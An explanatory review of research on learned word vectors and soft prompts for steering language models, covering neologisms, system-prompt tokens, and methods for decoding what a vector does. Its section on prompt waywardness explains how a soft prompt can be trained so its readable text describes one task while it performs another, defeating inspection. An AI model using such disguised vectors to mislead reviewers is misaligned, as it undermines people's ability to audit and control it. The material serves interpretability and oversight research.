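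With β = 0.2, for example, the loss starts at about 1.4. If c rises to 10 and r falls to −10, the loss drops to about 0.15. If both responses become less probable, with c at −10 and r at −30, the gap between c and r is still 20, but the loss rises to about 2.1. Without the second term, training could lower the loss while making both responses improbable, and the model could then write something else entirely.

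The choice of loss made a large difference. Ordinary training on the preferred responses closed 70% of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples, while APO-up closed 92%. For a word meant to make the model say "like" as often as possible, ordinary training closed 30% of the gap and APO-up closed 103%. *Concept Tokens* (2026) instead learns a vector from written definitions of a concept.

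TinyTE applies its shift at every word of the prompt. A neologism occupies one position, so it can affect the answer only through later positions that attend to it. This makes the neologism results on whole answers, some hundreds of words long, more surprising.

### Results on simple and complex concepts

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 new questions. They counted words or sentences where they could, and had Gemini-2.5-Pro grade the other concepts from 1 to 10.

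| Concept | Measure | Default | Training examples | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short text | Words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Saying "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | Grade | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Grade | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
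| Wrong answers | Grade | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average is 92%. A score above 100% means the model went further than its training examples. Long text is the clear exception. A detailed written instruction to be exhaustive closed only 39% of the same gap, so this small model may be limited in how much it will write, whatever the prompt contains.

These measures don't assess whether the answers are still good. A 54-word answer counts as a success even if it leaves out what the user needed. The test described earlier is stricter because it also grades fluency and usefulness. It comes from AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods. Hewitt and colleagues picked five of its concepts at random, including references to islands and to payments. In one training example for the islands word, the answer to a question about promotion describes feeling "surrounded by water with no way to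 get to the promotion mainland".

On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 overall. Prompts containing the written description of the concept scored 1.72 to 1.92, and prompts with neither scored 0.4 or less. The word for payments scored lowest. Its answers always mentioned payments but followed the user's request less closely. Gemma had written the training examples with the description in its prompt, so in this test the new word reproduces something the model could already do when given the description in English.

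Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Their new word for answers under 50 words cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, which closed 95.5% of the gap. The instruction used to create the training data closed 94.8%. A word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69%, compared with 86% for the instruction. A second model graded the answers for accuracy and relevance, and the median grade was 9 out of 10 for every method.

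Both words beat LoRA, even though LoRA trained 3.4 million numbers and the neologism only 4,096. But Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and didn't tune them for LoRA. Their LoRA model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, which suggests poor settings more than a weakness of the method.

Examples in the prompt can also teach a model a new word, without training. For the five concepts other than long and short text, Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma ten examples of how to use each word. Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, compared with 101% for the trained vectors. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 86%. Much of the trained word's lead may therefore come from how poorly a small model learns from examples. Hewitt and colleagues trained no words for the Gemini models, so it isn't clear how much a stronger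 model would gain from them.

### New sentences and combinations

Hewitt and colleagues had trained each of Gemma's new words in only one sentence, but people use a word in many. When they changed the phrasing, for instance to "Answer in a ~short manner", the average score for the same five concepts fell from 101% to 75%. With two new words in one request, it fell to 52%. They then retrained the words with 16 phrasings, six of them negative, for about ten times as many steps. This raised the scores to 96% for other phrasings and 76% for pairs. The score for negation, where 100% means that "not" removes every trace of the concept, rose from 76% to 89%.

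They also trained three words together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for "likely" answers, meaning those to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The last is the most interesting because no one knows how to describe it in English. When the prompt used the trained word, Gemma gave a likely answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the request combined all three concepts, the trained words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39, where 1 means every answer met every demand.

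However, the word for "likely" seems to partly mean "short". It produced short answers 63% of the time, and the word for "short" produced likely answers 72% of the time, more often than the word for "likely" did. Hewitt and colleagues reply that brevity can't be the whole meaning, because requests for a likely answer with numbers rarely produced a short one (4%). Of those answers, 24% were likely, up from 10% when the request was only for numbers. So the word has some effect beyond length, but a much smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

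New words trained separately can interfere with each other. Park and colleagues trained two words, each alone and in a single phrasing. When they put both in one request, the answers stayed fairly short, at 82 words, but the word for schoolchildren closed only 23% of its gap.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, got better results by combining each new word with other tasks during training. Each of their words consists of 20 vectors. In one experiment, they taught a small Qwen2.5 model to perform operations on digits, such as sorting them or adding one to each, and then froze it. Next they trained a word for a new operation, such as shifting the digits to the right, so that 472 becomes 247. They left one old operation out of the new word's training examples and later asked the model to combine it with the new one.

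The word for shifting passed this test 46% of the time when its training examples contained no other operation, and 72% of the time when they combined up to three operations. For the word for turning odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1, accuracy rose from 36% to 85%. Five vectors per word were enough for familiar combinations, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones declined beyond 20 vectors, probably because a longer word can fit more of the details of its training examples.

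Two words that Berthon and colleagues had trained separately also worked together. They found the same with Llama-3.2-3B, using one word for each of two forms of logical argument. The prompts in that test still contained a definition and an example of each form, so the model didn't have to get the whole meaning from the words. Radevski and colleagues instead train a separate token that joins two instructions.

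### Asking the model what the word means

A user can also ask a model to explain a word that researchers have added to it. Hewitt and colleagues call the reply a self-verbalization. Gemma had learned the new words only from examples of answers, without descriptions, so its replies were not guaranteed to be informative.

Their best-known case began with the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it gave a list that included "no", "absence" and "lack", along with a false explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to questions for Gemma, and the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model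 did not have the trained vector.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people would think is unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. They checked that it doesn't share word pieces with an obvious synonym such as "laconic". They didn't ask people what a "lack answer" might be, though, and some might also guess that it means a sparse one. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so similar training data may explain why the effect carried over between them.

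In what the researchers call plug-in evaluation, they replace the new word with the model's description of it and measure whether the behaviour follows. This checks descriptions that the model might have invented. Single synonyms did poorly on average. Gemma's most common synonym for each word closed 25% of the gap, and the best one closed 39%. Longer descriptions did much better. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap, close to the 92% closed by the new words themselves.

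### Where the descriptions fail

Many of the synonyms seem to come from the starting word much more than from training. The word for saying "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short text began as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Some of these shortened the answers, but "accurate" alone closed 27% of the gap, so part of the effect was there before training. Hewitt and colleagues don't report how randomly chosen words would score, so the more modest results for synonyms are hard to interpret.

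Longer descriptions can pass the plug-in test without being accurate. In one reply to the questionnaire, Gemma described flattering responses as "almost robotic, and often overly formal", but other replies were full of compliments to the user. Gemini could pick up the flattery from those replies despite the wrong description, and the instruction it wrote closed 100% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the word for "like".

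The instruction for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. That instruction was to reply with random words or strings of characters. The training examples were factually wrong answers, which are quite different, but a judge that grades wrongness scores both highly. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description can cause the measured behaviour, but anyone who wants to know what the vector does would still have to compare the two kinds of answer.

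Park and colleagues got more sensible synonyms from Mistral, such as "childlike" and "simple" for the schoolchildren word and "brief" and "succinct" for the short one. But when they asked for a description, the model sometimes made up words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They guess that these were attempts to write the new word, which had never appeared in the answers the model was trained on. Hewitt and colleagues prevent this by not letting the model generate the new token.

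### One vector in place of a long prompt

A single vector can also replace thousands of words of instructions. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) set out to replace system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, with a single learned token. They call it a Behavior-Equivalent Token.

Training a vector only so that the model could recite the original prompt from it gave worse results than using no prompt at all. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74% without a system prompt, 82% with the full prompt and 2% with the vector. Such a vector contains both the prompt's text and a command to repeat it, and the command interferes with solving the problems.

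Dong and colleagues therefore split the two jobs. They first train one vector, once per model, on about a gigabyte of text, as a general signal to repeat whatever came before. For each system prompt, they then train a second vector so that the model can recite the prompt when it reads both vectors. They also train the second vector to replace the prompt when the model answers users' questions, by matching the next-token probabilities the model produces with the full prompt. Matching these probabilities gets 90% of the weight in the loss. After training, the model uses only the second vector.

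They report that the token keeps about 98% of the full prompt's performance on average, but that figure overstates the token's effect, because some models did nearly as well with no prompt. Hewitt and colleagues measure their words by how much of the gap between no prompt and the full prompt they close. By that measure, the token averages about 91% across four models and two tests, ranging from 62% to 106%. The clearest success was role-playing with Qwen3-4B, whose win rate against reference answers was 39% without a prompt, 94.5% with the full prompt and 93% with the token. In one example, the model with the token also followed the original prompt's instruction not to reveal that it was an AI.

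The two-vector design also made training more reliable. With the separate signal for repeating text, five runs with the smallest Llama model all scored close to 43% on GSM8K. Without it, five runs scored between 7% and 41%, so the same recipe can produce a good vector or a useless one depending on the random starting point.

### A test in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* includes tests on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, from three families. It mainly aims to keep bad behaviour out of a model during later training, but it also examines what its new words do in a frozen model.

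The aim was to learn words that a model could recognize and name as well as obey. In trials on two smaller Qwen models, training with "Give me a … answer" alone failed to produce such a word in 11 of 12 cases. The words met this standard once training included questions such as whether an answer contains the concept, or which of two answers contains more of it. So a word may steer a model well even if the model can't apply it to examples, which may help explain why some self-verbalizations are inaccurate.

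The resulting word was a weak steering tool. The researchers used it as the entire system prompt and compared it with an English sentence asking for dangerous sports or financial advice, measuring how much each raised the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one. The English sentence multiplied the odds by at least 50. The new word multiplied them by two to five in Qwen3.6-27B and had no effect in Gemma-4-31B. In OLMo-3.1-32B it had some effect, but so did any other single word, including "thing". Hewitt and colleagues' results on a small model therefore don't necessarily carry over to other words trained on examples of a concept. This wasn't a direct test of their recipe, though, because the word stood alone and most of its training consisted of other kinds of question.

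The models' own descriptions varied just as much. Each model was asked for one-word meanings of the new word for reckless sports advice. Qwen most often answered "imbalance", but also gave "risky", "careless" and "negligence". Gemma's top answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's answers included "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word training had started from.

### How long the trained vectors grow

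Hewitt and colleagues penalized long vectors in some runs because they worried that such vectors might behave oddly in other contexts. The term they added to the loss was

penalty = 0.1 × max(length − 1, 0)

With 16 training phrasings, the penalty raised the average score in the original test sentence from 94% to 106%, so strong control doesn't seem to require an abnormally long vector. The penalty lowered the score for pairs of new words from 76% to 54%, but raised it from 76% to 89% for pairs with one word negated. Hewitt and colleagues don't report the vectors' final lengths, with or without the penalty.

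*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* limits the length of a new word's vector to the median in each model's vocabulary. This makes more sense than one limit for all models, because typical lengths vary widely between them. In its trials on small models, removing the length penalty barely changed how well the new words worked as names for their concepts.

Models can also work with input vectors far longer than any in their original training. Kielian and colleagues produced vectors from recorded speech for Qwen2.5-1.5B that were nearly 13 times as long as the model's average token embedding. Limiting a vector's length also doesn't restrict its direction. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites earlier work by Bailey and colleagues, who found that soft prompts lie outside the normal distribution of token embeddings.

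## The case that a vector's effect cannot be read from nearby words

The simplest way to put what a trained vector does into words is nearest-token reading, which names the token whose embedding is closest to the vector. For a soft prompt of several vectors, this gives one token per vector, and the tokens together form a text. In 2021, researchers showed that this text can be almost anything, regardless of what the soft prompt does.

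### A prompt that reads as one task and performs another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) hypothesize in *Prompt Waywardness* that for any language model, any task and almost any text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out the text but which performs the task nearly as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. The text can describe a different task or even contradict the one the prompt performs.

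The argument has three premises. First, many different vectors share the same nearest token. Second, the model responds to the vector itself, and its many layers can turn a small difference in the input into a large difference in the output. Third, gradient descent can find, among all the vectors that share a given nearest token, some that produce the desired effect. The first premise follows from geometry, but the other two need to be tested by experiment.

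To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary prompt tuning:

total loss = task loss + γ × distance to the chosen text

The distance is the squared straight-line distance between each trained vector and the matching text token's embedding, averaged over the positions. γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ at 0.01, the value in the main tests, moving every vector to a squared distance of 10 from its token adds 0.1 to the loss, so the move reduces the total loss only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.1. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a very large γ keeps the vectors very close to the text's embeddings and ruins performance on the task.

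The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. The researchers chose 62 texts, made up of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For every pairing of task and text, they trained a soft prompt with three random seeds, starting from the text's embeddings. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the penalty. Word overlap in the table is an F1 score, which is 100% when the nearest tokens contain exactly the words of the chosen text.

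| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 96% |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86% |

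Every task except TREC reached an overlap of at least 94% with an accuracy loss of 2% or less, out of five tasks tested. Instructions for other tasks were usually harder to imitate than random sentences. On SST-5, for example, prompts imitating such instructions lost 3.3% of accuracy, compared with 0.7% for prompts imitating random sentences. Prompts that read as a correct description of the task lost 1.6% on average, about the same as prompts that read as something unrelated.

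An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong, and in some of the published examples that word is a clue to the task. In a prompt for grading film reviews, a sentence about "passive sheep" came out as "terrible sheep". In a prompt for news topics, "Fact 1 and Fact 2" became "Fact 1 Category Fact 2". But Khashabi and colleagues also found prompts with no wrong words. The one that reproduced the sheep sentence exactly was 51.2% accurate, against 53.6% for the version with "terrible", so removing the clue lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points.

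The effect was stronger in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). The effect also depended on prompt length. The overlap stayed below 60% for texts of four tokens, but for texts of 14 or more it was close to 100%, with little loss of accuracy. Neologisms and steering tokens often consist of a single vector, so this experiment doesn't show that someone could give one of them any reading they liked.

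### Why so many vectors share a reading

Suppose that, in two dimensions, "table" is at (0, 0), "river" is at (10, 0) and "sing" is at (0, 10). Every point with both coordinates below 5 is closest to "table", and this region extends forever to the left and downward. The points (−1, 0), (−3, 0) and (−40, −20) would therefore all be read as "table".

Suppose a model classifies film reviews when the first coordinate is below −2 and does something else otherwise. The points (−1, 0) and (−3, 0) both read as "table", but only the second makes the model classify reviews. The points (4, 0) and (6, 0) have the same effect, although one reads as "table" and the other as "river". The borders between readings depend only on where the tokens are, so they need not match the borders between behaviours, which depend on the whole model.

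Khashabi and colleagues prove that every token has such a region. If the closest other token is at distance d, then the infinitely many points less than d/2 from the first token are all closer to it than to any other. The proof works for any measure of distance. In their experiments, however, they took the token with the highest dot product, which is not a distance. Multiplying a vector by any positive number scales all of its dot products equally, so its reading stays the same. Each region is therefore a wedge that extends from the origin without limit.

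The experiments show that a model can behave differently at different points in the same region. The infinite number of points in a region wouldn't prove this by itself, because the model could behave the same way at all of them. Regions in real models are also large, as the random-noise test on the Nemotron model showed, and each extra token gives training more numbers to adjust. GPT-2 Large has embeddings of 1,280 numbers, so with a 14-token prompt, training can adjust 17,920 numbers without changing any of the 14 readings. Shorter prompts have fewer numbers to adjust, which is probably why they were harder to disguise.

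### Readings in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a recent language model, so its numbers are best treated as historical. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards and was never trained to follow instructions. The trend across model sizes suggests that the effect would persist, but it is based on only four models from one family.

There is recent evidence that the nearest tokens can fail to reveal what a prompt does, even when nobody has tried to disguise the prompt. In the clearest case, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each for a frozen Qwen3 model with 2 billion parameters. Two made the model add the numbers in a list, and two made it multiply them. The model gave exactly the right answer for 86% to 100% of new lists. All 40 vectors had the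 same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The nearest token therefore did not distinguish addition from multiplication, even though the vectors were close to it.

In other cases too, the nearest tokens don't reveal what a vector does. On the project page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the tokens nearest to a soft prompt trained for concise answers include "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the word for reckless sports advice started training at "thing", and "thing" was still its nearest token after training in all three large models. Yet the frozen models could use the word to tell reckless answers from safe ones with at least 93% accuracy.

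As that example suggests, the nearest token often shows where training began. In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024) found that the starting point strongly affects where trained vectors end up. They also found that models could work well with vectors from regions of the embedding space that were entirely new to them.

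In one of the best examples of readable vectors, Radevski and colleagues found that steering tokens for answer length were closest to numbers such as "50" and "70", which matched the limits the tokens stood for. But each token started as the average of the embeddings in its written instruction, so some of that resemblance was there from the start.

Lester and colleagues (2021) found stronger evidence that training itself can move vectors towards relevant words. The five tokens nearest each vector in their soft prompts tended to be related in meaning to one another, which was not true of random vectors. The names of a task's possible answers appeared among the neighbours even when training had started from other words. In prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, common neighbours included "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of the questions were about nature or science. A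 reader could guess part of the subject from these words, but not what the prompt made the model do with it.

A more direct test is to replace each trained vector with its nearest token and see how much of the effect remains. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* does this for soft prompts of one to three vectors that help an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model find objects in specialized images, such as aerial photographs. The replacement tokens still beat the unmodified model on six of eight image sets, where they kept about a third of the trained prompt's gain. Over all eight sets, they kept about a quarter. Most of the effect therefore lies in the part of the vector that the nearest token does not capture. The nearest tokens were also hard to interpret, because they stayed close to the blank space from which training had started.

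### Decoding a prompt through the model

One reply is that nearest-token reading is the wrong method, because it involves only each vector on its own and leaves out what the model does with it. Several teams have tried to decode soft prompts by using more of the model.

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced a method called InSPEcT. It runs the soft prompt through the model and copies the prompt's hidden states at one layer. The model is then given a second text, which lists several tasks with a short description of each and ends in a row of placeholder tokens. InSPEcT replaces the placeholders' hidden states with the copied ones, and the model continues the list by describing the soft prompt's task.

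They tested this on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the same five tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. The best descriptions named every possible answer and had a word-overlap score of 0.8 to 0.9 with descriptions written by people or paraphrases of those descriptions. Longer prompts and prompts that performed their task better gave better descriptions. The results leave out TREC, where both accuracy and descriptions were poor.

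InSPEcT works only with the right pair of layers, one to copy from and one to copy into. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 1,024 possible pairs, and most of them produce nonsense. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) therefore trained a translator. The researchers made 5,500 small classification tasks, trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each, and trained a copy of the same Llama model to list a task's possible answers from its soft prompt. On tasks held out from training, the translator recovered 80% of the answers, while InSPEcT recovered none. On TREC, the translator recovered 83% and InSPEcT 16%.

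A second translator, trained on only 539 language tasks, covered a wider range of tasks but was much less accurate. Kongsomjit and colleagues used its translations as ordinary written prompts and compared the model's answers with the correct ones. The translations scored 0.22, about 32% of the 0.70 that the original soft prompts achieved. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%. The 32% figure understates the quality of the translations, though. Even the correct instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so much of the gap comes from this model's limited ability to follow written instructions.

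More worryingly, a reader may be unable to tell a wrong translation from a right one by its wording. For the soft prompt that graded film reviews, the second translator wrote a fluent instruction to sort sentences into invitations, requests for retweets and other information. The translator was also trained only on descriptions of tasks, so it can describe what a soft prompt is for but not how the model carries it out. If a prompt made the model judge reviews by their length, the translation might still be "classify the review as positive or negative".

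Another option is to ask the model itself, as Hewitt and colleagues did with their new words. When asked about the vectors of the arithmetic prompts alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. When given an addition prompt followed by the numbers 53 and 93 and asked what the task was, it replied, "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" That may be closer to running the prompt than to reading it, since the model needs an input before it can describe the task. The descriptions were also unreliable. With the prompt for adding single-digit numbers, the model got 96% of sums right but usually described the task as continuing a sequence.

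In the image experiments, the same team checked how much of a description came from the soft prompt. They had the model describe the objects in the training images with the soft prompt in place, condensed the descriptions into a written prompt, and gave it to the unmodified model. With this prompt, the model scored 12.5 on a 100-point measure of detection accuracy, compared with 14.7 for the best soft prompts. But the same procedure without any soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the written prompt's success came from the model seeing the images rather than from decoding the soft prompt.

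*Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (Chen, Li and He, 2024) explains a soft prompt as a weighted mixture of written concepts. GPT-4o writes sentences about each possible answer, such as what a positive review looks like, and a text encoder turns the selected sentences into vectors. Training then finds a mixture of these vectors that can replace the soft prompt. With one vector and the full training data, BERT-Large, an older language model, reached 90.7% accuracy on SST-2 with the mixture and 91.0% with the original prompt.

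However, training adjusts the concept vectors as well as their weights, so the vectors can move away from the meaning of their sentences. Khashabi and colleagues found the same problem with nearest tokens. Chen, Li and He prove that some set of concept vectors and weights can match any soft prompt as closely as one likes, so a close match is no evidence that the sentences explain the prompt.

### From a repeatable effect to a foreseeable one

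People disagree about embeddings partly because they treat three claims as one: that a vector has an effect, that the effect can be repeated, and that a person can predict it by examining the vector. The waywardness experiment supports the first two. In it, a prompt that reads as computer code makes the model grade film reviews across a whole test set that the prompt was not trained on.

A saved vector can have a repeatable effect even when retraining doesn't reliably produce one that works equally well, as some of Dong and colleagues' training runs showed. In the image experiments, they tested each of eight saved prompts three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.51 points. When they retrained the prompts from different random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the score and was, on average, about eight times as large as LoRA's.

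A prompt's effect can be hard to foresee even when the prompt is made of real words. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) say a readable prompt should be faithful, meaning that the text has the same effect as the vectors, and scrutable, meaning that a person can make sense of the text. They used an existing method that searches for prompts made only of ordinary tokens, which are perfectly faithful because nothing is lost in converting them to text. The best five-token prompt for classifying film reviews in a small GPT-2 model was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with an accuracy of 81%. When they also rewarded natural-sounding text, the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" and accuracy fell to 71%. Neither prompt is scrutable, because a person can't tell from the words what it does.

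Ramati and colleagues' test for hidden bias is the best evidence that decoding can help with prediction. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The data contain accidental shortcuts, such as the word "outside", which appears more often when the second sentence follows from the first. The researchers used InSPEcT to ask which features each prompt relied on, and counted how often known shortcut words came up. The model tended to give the matching answer too often when these words came up, while its average bias was close to zero when they didn't.

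This goes further than naming the task, because the decoded text gave information about a mistake the model would make. But it is a tendency across many prompts saved at different stages of training, so a prompt with a clean description could still be biased. Ramati and colleagues and Kongsomjit and colleagues also worked with prompts trained only to perform a task. Anyone who has to approve a vector supplied by someone else needs a harder test, in which prompts are trained to mislead the decoder, as Khashabi and colleagues trained theirs to mislead nearest-token reading.

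## Whether small changes act smoothly or erratically

People can control a model with a vector they can't interpret, as long as they can predict the effect of changing it. Predicting the effect is easiest if the model responds smoothly, so that a small change has a small effect and a larger change has a larger effect of the same kind. How smoothly a model responds depends on the size and direction of the change, and on how close the model was to choosing a different token.

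### Why direction matters so much

Suppose a model is about to answer "yes" or "no", and call the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" the gap. The gradient g of this gap lists how fast it changes with each entry of an input embedding. For a small enough change δ to that embedding,

change in gap ≈ g · δ = |g| |δ| cos θ

where |g| and |δ| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. A change of a given length has the most effect when it points along g and almost none when it is at right angles to g.

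In 4,096 dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular to each other, so only about 1/64 of a random vector's length typically lies along g.

For example, suppose the gap is 2, which makes "yes" 88% likely if only the two answers count, and g has length 8. A change of length 0.25 pointing directly against g lowers the gap by 2 and makes the answers equally likely. A random change of the same length typically raises or lowers the gap by about 0.03, with equal chance of either, so the probability of "yes" stays close to 88%.

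The difference between aligned and random changes grows when more tokens are changed. If 100 tokens with equally long gradients each get an aligned change, the total effect is 100 times that of one token. The effects of random changes partly cancel, so their total is typically only 10 times the effect of one random change. The aligned changes then have about 640 times the effect of the random ones.

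Gradient descent finds aligned directions because it follows the gradient at every step, but each prompt has its own gradient, and a single trained vector has to work for all of them. If the gradients of 700 training prompts were all at right angles to each other, the best single vector would have a cosine of only 1/√700, or about 0.04, with each of them, and would do no better than a random vector on a new prompt. So when a short trained vector has a strong effect on new prompts, the gradients of different prompts are probably substantially aligned.

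Work on hidden states gives another reason why random changes do so little. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random change falls in directions that don't affect the output. The rest raises and lowers the scores of many tokens without favouring any one trait.

### Where the approximation fails

The gradient changes as an embedding moves. The second-order term in the approximation grows with the square of the length of δ, so it can be negligible when δ is short and dominate when δ is long. If a change of length 1 has a first-order effect of +1 logit and a second-order effect of −0.1, a change of length 10 in the same direction has effects of +10 and −10 logits, which cancel out.

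The approximation can also fail for extremely small changes, because computers round every number they store. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied both extremely small and large changes in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved an input embedding in various directions and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

For changes of length 0.1, the effect depended on direction roughly as the gradients predict. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the most sensitive direction moved the final hidden state by 615 units per unit of change, and the least sensitive direction barely moved it. If the response stayed linear, a change of length 0.1 in the most sensitive direction would move the hidden state by about 60. Final hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have a length of about 140, so the linear approximation probably fails well before a change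 in that direction reaches length 1.

With a change of 10⁻¹⁰, rounding errors grew from layer to layer in much the same way whether the change was in a sensitive, an insensitive or a random direction. Still smaller changes were rounded away and left the output identical. Islam and colleagues call the three ranges, from largest changes to smallest, signal-dominated, chaotic and constant.

The measured changes were smaller than the word "chaotic" suggests. When the researchers increased a microscopic change in tiny steps, most steps had no effect and a few caused sudden jumps. But Llama's final hidden state moved by at most 0.0001 in total on one set of prompts and 0.015 on the other. The gap between the top two logits averaged more than 0.5. A shift of 0.015 could close a gap that size only if the two tokens' output embeddings were more than 30 units apart.

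To get erratic choices of token, the researchers had to move the prompt about France to a point where the top two tokens were almost tied. They then tested a grid of points around it, each 10⁻¹⁰ from the next. The top token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 patches.

Averaging removed much of this irregularity. In the most sensitive direction, a single measurement of the model's sensitivity was above 900, but the average over 100 slightly different starting points was about 600, close to the 615 that the gradient predicts. The response is therefore fairly smooth apart from rounding noise. A trained vector of length 1 is ten billion times as long as the changes in the chaotic range, so rounding affects steering mainly when two tokens are nearly tied.

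### How one token changes the rest of the answer

Near-ties are rare at any one token but common over a long answer. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, 63% of 1,000-token answers will differ somewhere. After the first difference, the model's input contains a different token, which changes its predictions for everything that follows.

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of one eighth. Logits of 20.02 and 20.05 therefore both round to 20, and the two tokens tie.

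Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in BF16 and in another 16-bit format. The models always chose the most likely token instead of sampling at random. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. When the researchers recomputed close logits with 32-bit numbers, the share of identical outputs rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics card, which confirms that near-ties between logits cause much of the difference.

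*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Changing the computing setup altered the wording of more than 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The final answers changed less often. Comparing one steered answer with one unsteered answer is therefore a poor test of steering, because the text can change even when the embeddings don't.

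Larger noise in the embeddings also affects some tokens much more than others. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, the probabilities of most tokens in a finished answer barely changed when noise was added to every embedding before them, but a few varied widely. The results from Roopa and Roopa's disguised prompts, described earlier, fit this pattern, since the answers that changed were mostly those with a small gap between the top two options.

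### Points between two words

Marro and colleagues tested a much larger change by moving an embedding in a straight line from one word to another. They recorded the probability of each next token along the way in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families.

When asked "Are ★ red?", where ★ was a blend whose embedding moved gradually from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3 shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". When asked whether ★ was a fruit, it answered "yes" at every point. Similarly, every point between cats and dogs counted as an animal, but the answer to whether the animal meows depended on the position. The models didn't seem to treat the blend as a third word, because when asked to repeat it, they gave only tokens related to the two original words.

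The probabilities change gradually, but the written answer changes abruptly. A model that always picks the most likely token outputs "yes" until "no" becomes more likely.

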